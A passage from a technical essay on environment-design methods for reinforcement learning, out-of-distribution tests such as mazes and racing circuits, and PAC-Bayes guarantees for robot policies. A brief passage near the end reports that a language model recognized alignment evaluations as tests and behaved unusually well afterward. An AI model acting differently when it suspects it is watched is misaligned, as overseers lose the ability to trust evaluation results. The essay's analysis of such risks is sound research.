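The paper's main comparison therefore used 25 walls. The table gives average returns over ten runs after 250 million steps. An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus the fraction of the time limit it used, so the returns are not success rates.

| Test maze | Random levels | PAIRED | Robust PLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Large corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
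| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average of all eight tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The researchers also used three of the eight mazes (Sixteen rooms, Labyrinth and Maze) to choose the training settings, so the scores on those may be too high. They did not use PerfectMaze for this, and robust PLR did twice as well there as random sampling.

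A maze's grade can be found by counting its walls. A *perfect maze* has exactly one route between any two open squares. Drawn in the usual way on a 13-by-13 grid, with corridors and walls one square wide, it has 49 cells and 48 passages between them. These take up 97 squares and leave $169-97=72$ walls, which is more than a budget of 25 or 50 allows. The maze is therefore outside $\Theta$ even though the grid is no bigger, and anyone who publishes a test maze can make its grade clear by stating its wall count.

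The robust PLR agent succeeded partly because it had learned an approximate right-hand rule, following the wall on its right. This rule finds the exit of a perfect maze of any size, but it can fail in a maze with loops, where the agent may circle a free-standing block of walls forever. High scores on perfect mazes are therefore evidence that the agent can solve larger perfect mazes, but little evidence that it can solve mazes with loops.

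Results for ACCEL are similar. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that its student has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, but this guarantee again covers only $\Theta$. In Liu and Chen's runs, ACCEL did worse on handmade mazes than on random ones. Larger mazes are a problem for other methods too, and even DRED's best agent solved fewer than half of the enlarged ones.

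### Could the training curves draw a Formula One circuit?

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* also tested racing agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The training tracks were Bézier curves with up to 12 control points, which the paper states are too few to define the circuits. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) reuses the circuits and says they are guaranteed to be out of distribution for the same reason.

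A single Bézier curve can never exactly match a circuit that has both a straight and a bend, however many control points the curve has. Both coordinates of the curve are polynomials in the position along it. If one stretch is straight, so that $ax+by=c$ along it, then the polynomial $ax+by-c$ is zero at infinitely many points. It must therefore be zero everywhere, so the whole curve lies on one line.

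A racing car does not need an exact match, though. A Bézier curve with enough control points can follow any closed circuit as closely as desired, so Jiang says the format can in principle draw any closed curve. The circuits exceed a limit on the number of points, but the car, controls and rules stay the same, so they are best classed as larger levels. Jiang adds that they take longer to drive and are allowed at least 1,500 time steps instead of 1,000.

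The difficulty of the test depends on how closely a 12-point curve can match each circuit. A developer could measure this by fitting the best 12-point curve to each circuit and reporting the largest distance between the two, in road widths.

The average returns on the circuits are below. AttentionAgent is an earlier racing agent with a different kind of network, and its figures come from a single trained copy.

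| Agent | Average over 20 circuits | Worst circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tracks | 341 | 115 |
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 |
| AttentionAgent | 477 | −192 |

A full lap earns 1,000 points minus 0.1 per time step. The Australian circuit has a limit of 1,500 steps, so a full lap there earns at least 850 points. Robust PLR averaged 692 on this circuit, so some attempts must have ended before a full lap.

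The transfer makes some sense because random tracks sometimes contain hairpin bends and stretches of road that run side by side, as real circuits do. The agent also sees only the area around its car, so many of its views on a long circuit resemble views from training.

PAIRED's result needs a different explanation, because its agents failed inside the level space as well as outside it. They could no longer drive even the simple tracks of the original game. A transfer score is hard to interpret without a score on ordinary levels from $\Theta$.

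### Tests that no setting of the parameters can reproduce

Dennis and colleagues ran one experiment with levels the teacher could not produce, using a simulated one-legged hopping robot. During training, the teacher added a torque to each joint at each time step. It chose these torques without seeing what the robot was doing. The test changed the robot's mass and friction. No fixed sequence of torques can reproduce the effect of a heavier body, because that effect depends on how the body accelerates.

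The agent trained with PAIRED was more robust to these changes than one whose teacher minimized its return. That teacher had made the task impossible as soon as the researchers stopped limiting its strength, and its agent's reward fell to zero. The result favours regret as a training objective, but it does not show how much the added torques helped, because the experiment compared only these two ways of choosing them.

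The soft gym mat was a test of the same level for the humanoid TOCABI, because the training simulator had no soft ground. The policies trained with torques from random networks still crossed it.

Success on a level the generator cannot produce rules out every explanation of the agent's good training scores under which the agent would have failed that level. For example, a policy that crosses the mat cannot depend on the floor being hard. The more the test differs from training in ways that matter for behaviour, the more of these explanations it rules out.

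Passing these tests does not guarantee robustness, because the tests are a short list that people picked. Two policies can agree everywhere in $\Theta$ and on all 20 circuits, yet differ on another circuit. A pass on the mat also doesn't show how a policy would perform on ice. Researchers also tend to reuse a good test until they have, in effect, tuned their methods to it, as happened with three of the eight mazes.

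### Worst-case and statistical claims

A minimax regret guarantee covers every level in $\Theta$, including those that rarely occur, but it requires the developer to specify $\Theta$. A statistical guarantee bounds average performance and requires a random sample of deployment environments instead of a specified $\Theta$.

The simplest test applies to a policy that is already fixed. If the policy succeeds in all of 300 environments drawn independently from deployment, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a policy that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

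Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use the same environments both to train the policy and to bound its performance. They build on a version from 2018. *PAC* stands for "probably approximately correct". The method works as follows:

1. Choose a distribution $P_0$ over policies before looking at any data.
2. Draw $N$ environments from the deployment distribution $\mathcal D$, which can be unknown.
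3. Use them to find a better distribution over policies, $P$. The robot will act on a policy drawn from $P$.

Let the cost of an episode be between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the environments,

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\;\le\; C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

$C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ is the average cost in deployment, and $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the $N$ sampled environments. The square root corrects for having trained on those same environments. It grows as $P$ moves away from $P_0$, because a policy fitted closely to the sample may have memorized it, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. With $N=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is at least 0.195, so this form of the bound cannot guarantee more than 80.5% success. Majumdar and colleagues train with it but calculate their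 final figures from a tighter form.

In the main example, a simulated robot drives at a constant speed among 20 to 40 cylinders, using distance readings along 20 rays. There were 50 steering rules to choose from, and the true success rate was estimated in 100,000 new environments.

| Sampled environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
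| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

These bounds are far more useful than those on the sim-to-real gap, which often exceed the largest possible loss. More data tightens the guarantee but barely changes the policy's performance. A stronger guarantee doesn't always mean a better policy. With 100 environments and a continuous range of steering rules, the guarantee dropped to 77.6% while measured success rose to 92.5%.

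The guarantee is about average success across environments, so a robot with 82.2% guaranteed success could still fail every time in one environment out of six. Suppose the cheese and the dish are apart in 1% of deployment mazes. A sample of 100 mazes has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and a mouse that seeks the dish could pass with an excellent score. The statistical claim would still be correct, because the mouse fails in only 1% of mazes. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is.

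AttentionAgent shows the same difference between averages and worst cases. It beat robust PLR on 10 of the 20 circuits and had a fairly similar average, but its worst result was 420 points lower.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried the method on a small drone. They trained it in 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and it completed 18 of 20 real flights. The guarantee applies only to the simulated distribution. The real flights are consistent with that guarantee, but also with any true success rate from about 68% to 99%. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system calculated what one would have measured.

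### When the deployment distribution shifts

The 2020 paper adds a bound for deployment distributions $\mathcal D'$ that differ from the sampled one. The developer has to supply a limit $B$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D'\,\|\,\mathcal D)\le B$, then

$$C_{\mathcal D'}(P)\;\le\; B+\log \mathbb E\big[e^{C}\big],$$

where $C$ is the cost of an episode and the average is over environments from the original distribution and policies from $P$. The program estimates that average from the sample, with a correction like the square root above.

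In the example, thin cylinders were more common in training, while in the test every radius from 10 cm to 1.1 m was equally likely. The average radius rose by 11 cm, and $B$ was 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was 91.8%. Sampling 5,000 environments directly from the test distribution gave a guarantee of 89.0%, so protecting against every shift of this size lowered the guarantee by about nine percentage points.

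The divergence limits which shifts the bound can cover, as it did for the balls around a nominal model. Suppose the cheese and the dish are apart in 1% of sampled mazes and 10% of deployment mazes. The divergence is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.01}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.99}\approx0.145,$$

so a developer who sets $B=0.15$ is covered. If the sampled mazes never separate the two objects, the first term is infinite, and no finite $B$ is large enough even if deployment separates them only once in a million mazes. The bound covers changes in how often environments occur, not environments that the sampled distribution excludes.

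### Can the agent tell generated levels from real ones?

A policy can act differently in deployment only if something it observes differs. A developer can look for such differences by collecting equal numbers of episodes from generated and real environments, then training a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

If the best possible classifier is right with probability $a$, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated episodes is $2a-1$. If returns are between 0 and 1 and the recordings include the rewards, the policy's average return in the real environments differs from its average in the generated ones by at most $2a-1$. At 60% accuracy, the two averages differ by at most 0.2, and at 50% they are equal.

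A real classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so its failure to distinguish the episodes does not prove that they are alike. The test also covers only the policy and the real environments used to make the recordings. If the classifier succeeds, it may have used a harmless difference such as the colour of the floor. Training it on the internal activity of the agent's network, as Garcin and colleagues did to identify Procgen levels, comes closer to measuring what the agent can distinguish.

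If an agent can recognize generated levels, training does not rule out a policy that behaves well in those levels and differently elsewhere. Language models already recognize some tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model identified many alignment evaluations as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterward.

### What a robustness claim should state

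*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* warns against expecting its methods to produce robust policies if the free parameters do not match the target domain well enough. Readers can judge that match only if a claim includes the parameters. The table lists five items a claim should include, filled in for the paper's robust PLR racing agent.

| Item | What to report | The racing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
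| Encoding | The format of a level and its limits | A closed Bézier curve with up to 12 control points |
| Constants | Everything that never varies | Road width, grip, the car, no other traffic |
| Reached levels | How training chose levels, how many, and how they are distributed | Random tracks, with up to 8,000 in the store, over 5 million training steps |
| Regret estimate | The score that selected levels, and its known errors | Positive value loss, which ignores unexpected failures |
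| Tests outside $\Theta$ | Their grade, the average and worst results, and any use in tuning | 20 circuits, classed as larger levels, with an average of 534 and a worst result of 228 |

A statistical claim also needs to state the source of the sampled environments, their number and the confidence level. If it allows for a shift in the distribution, it should state the limit $B$ and the reason to believe that deployment stays within it.
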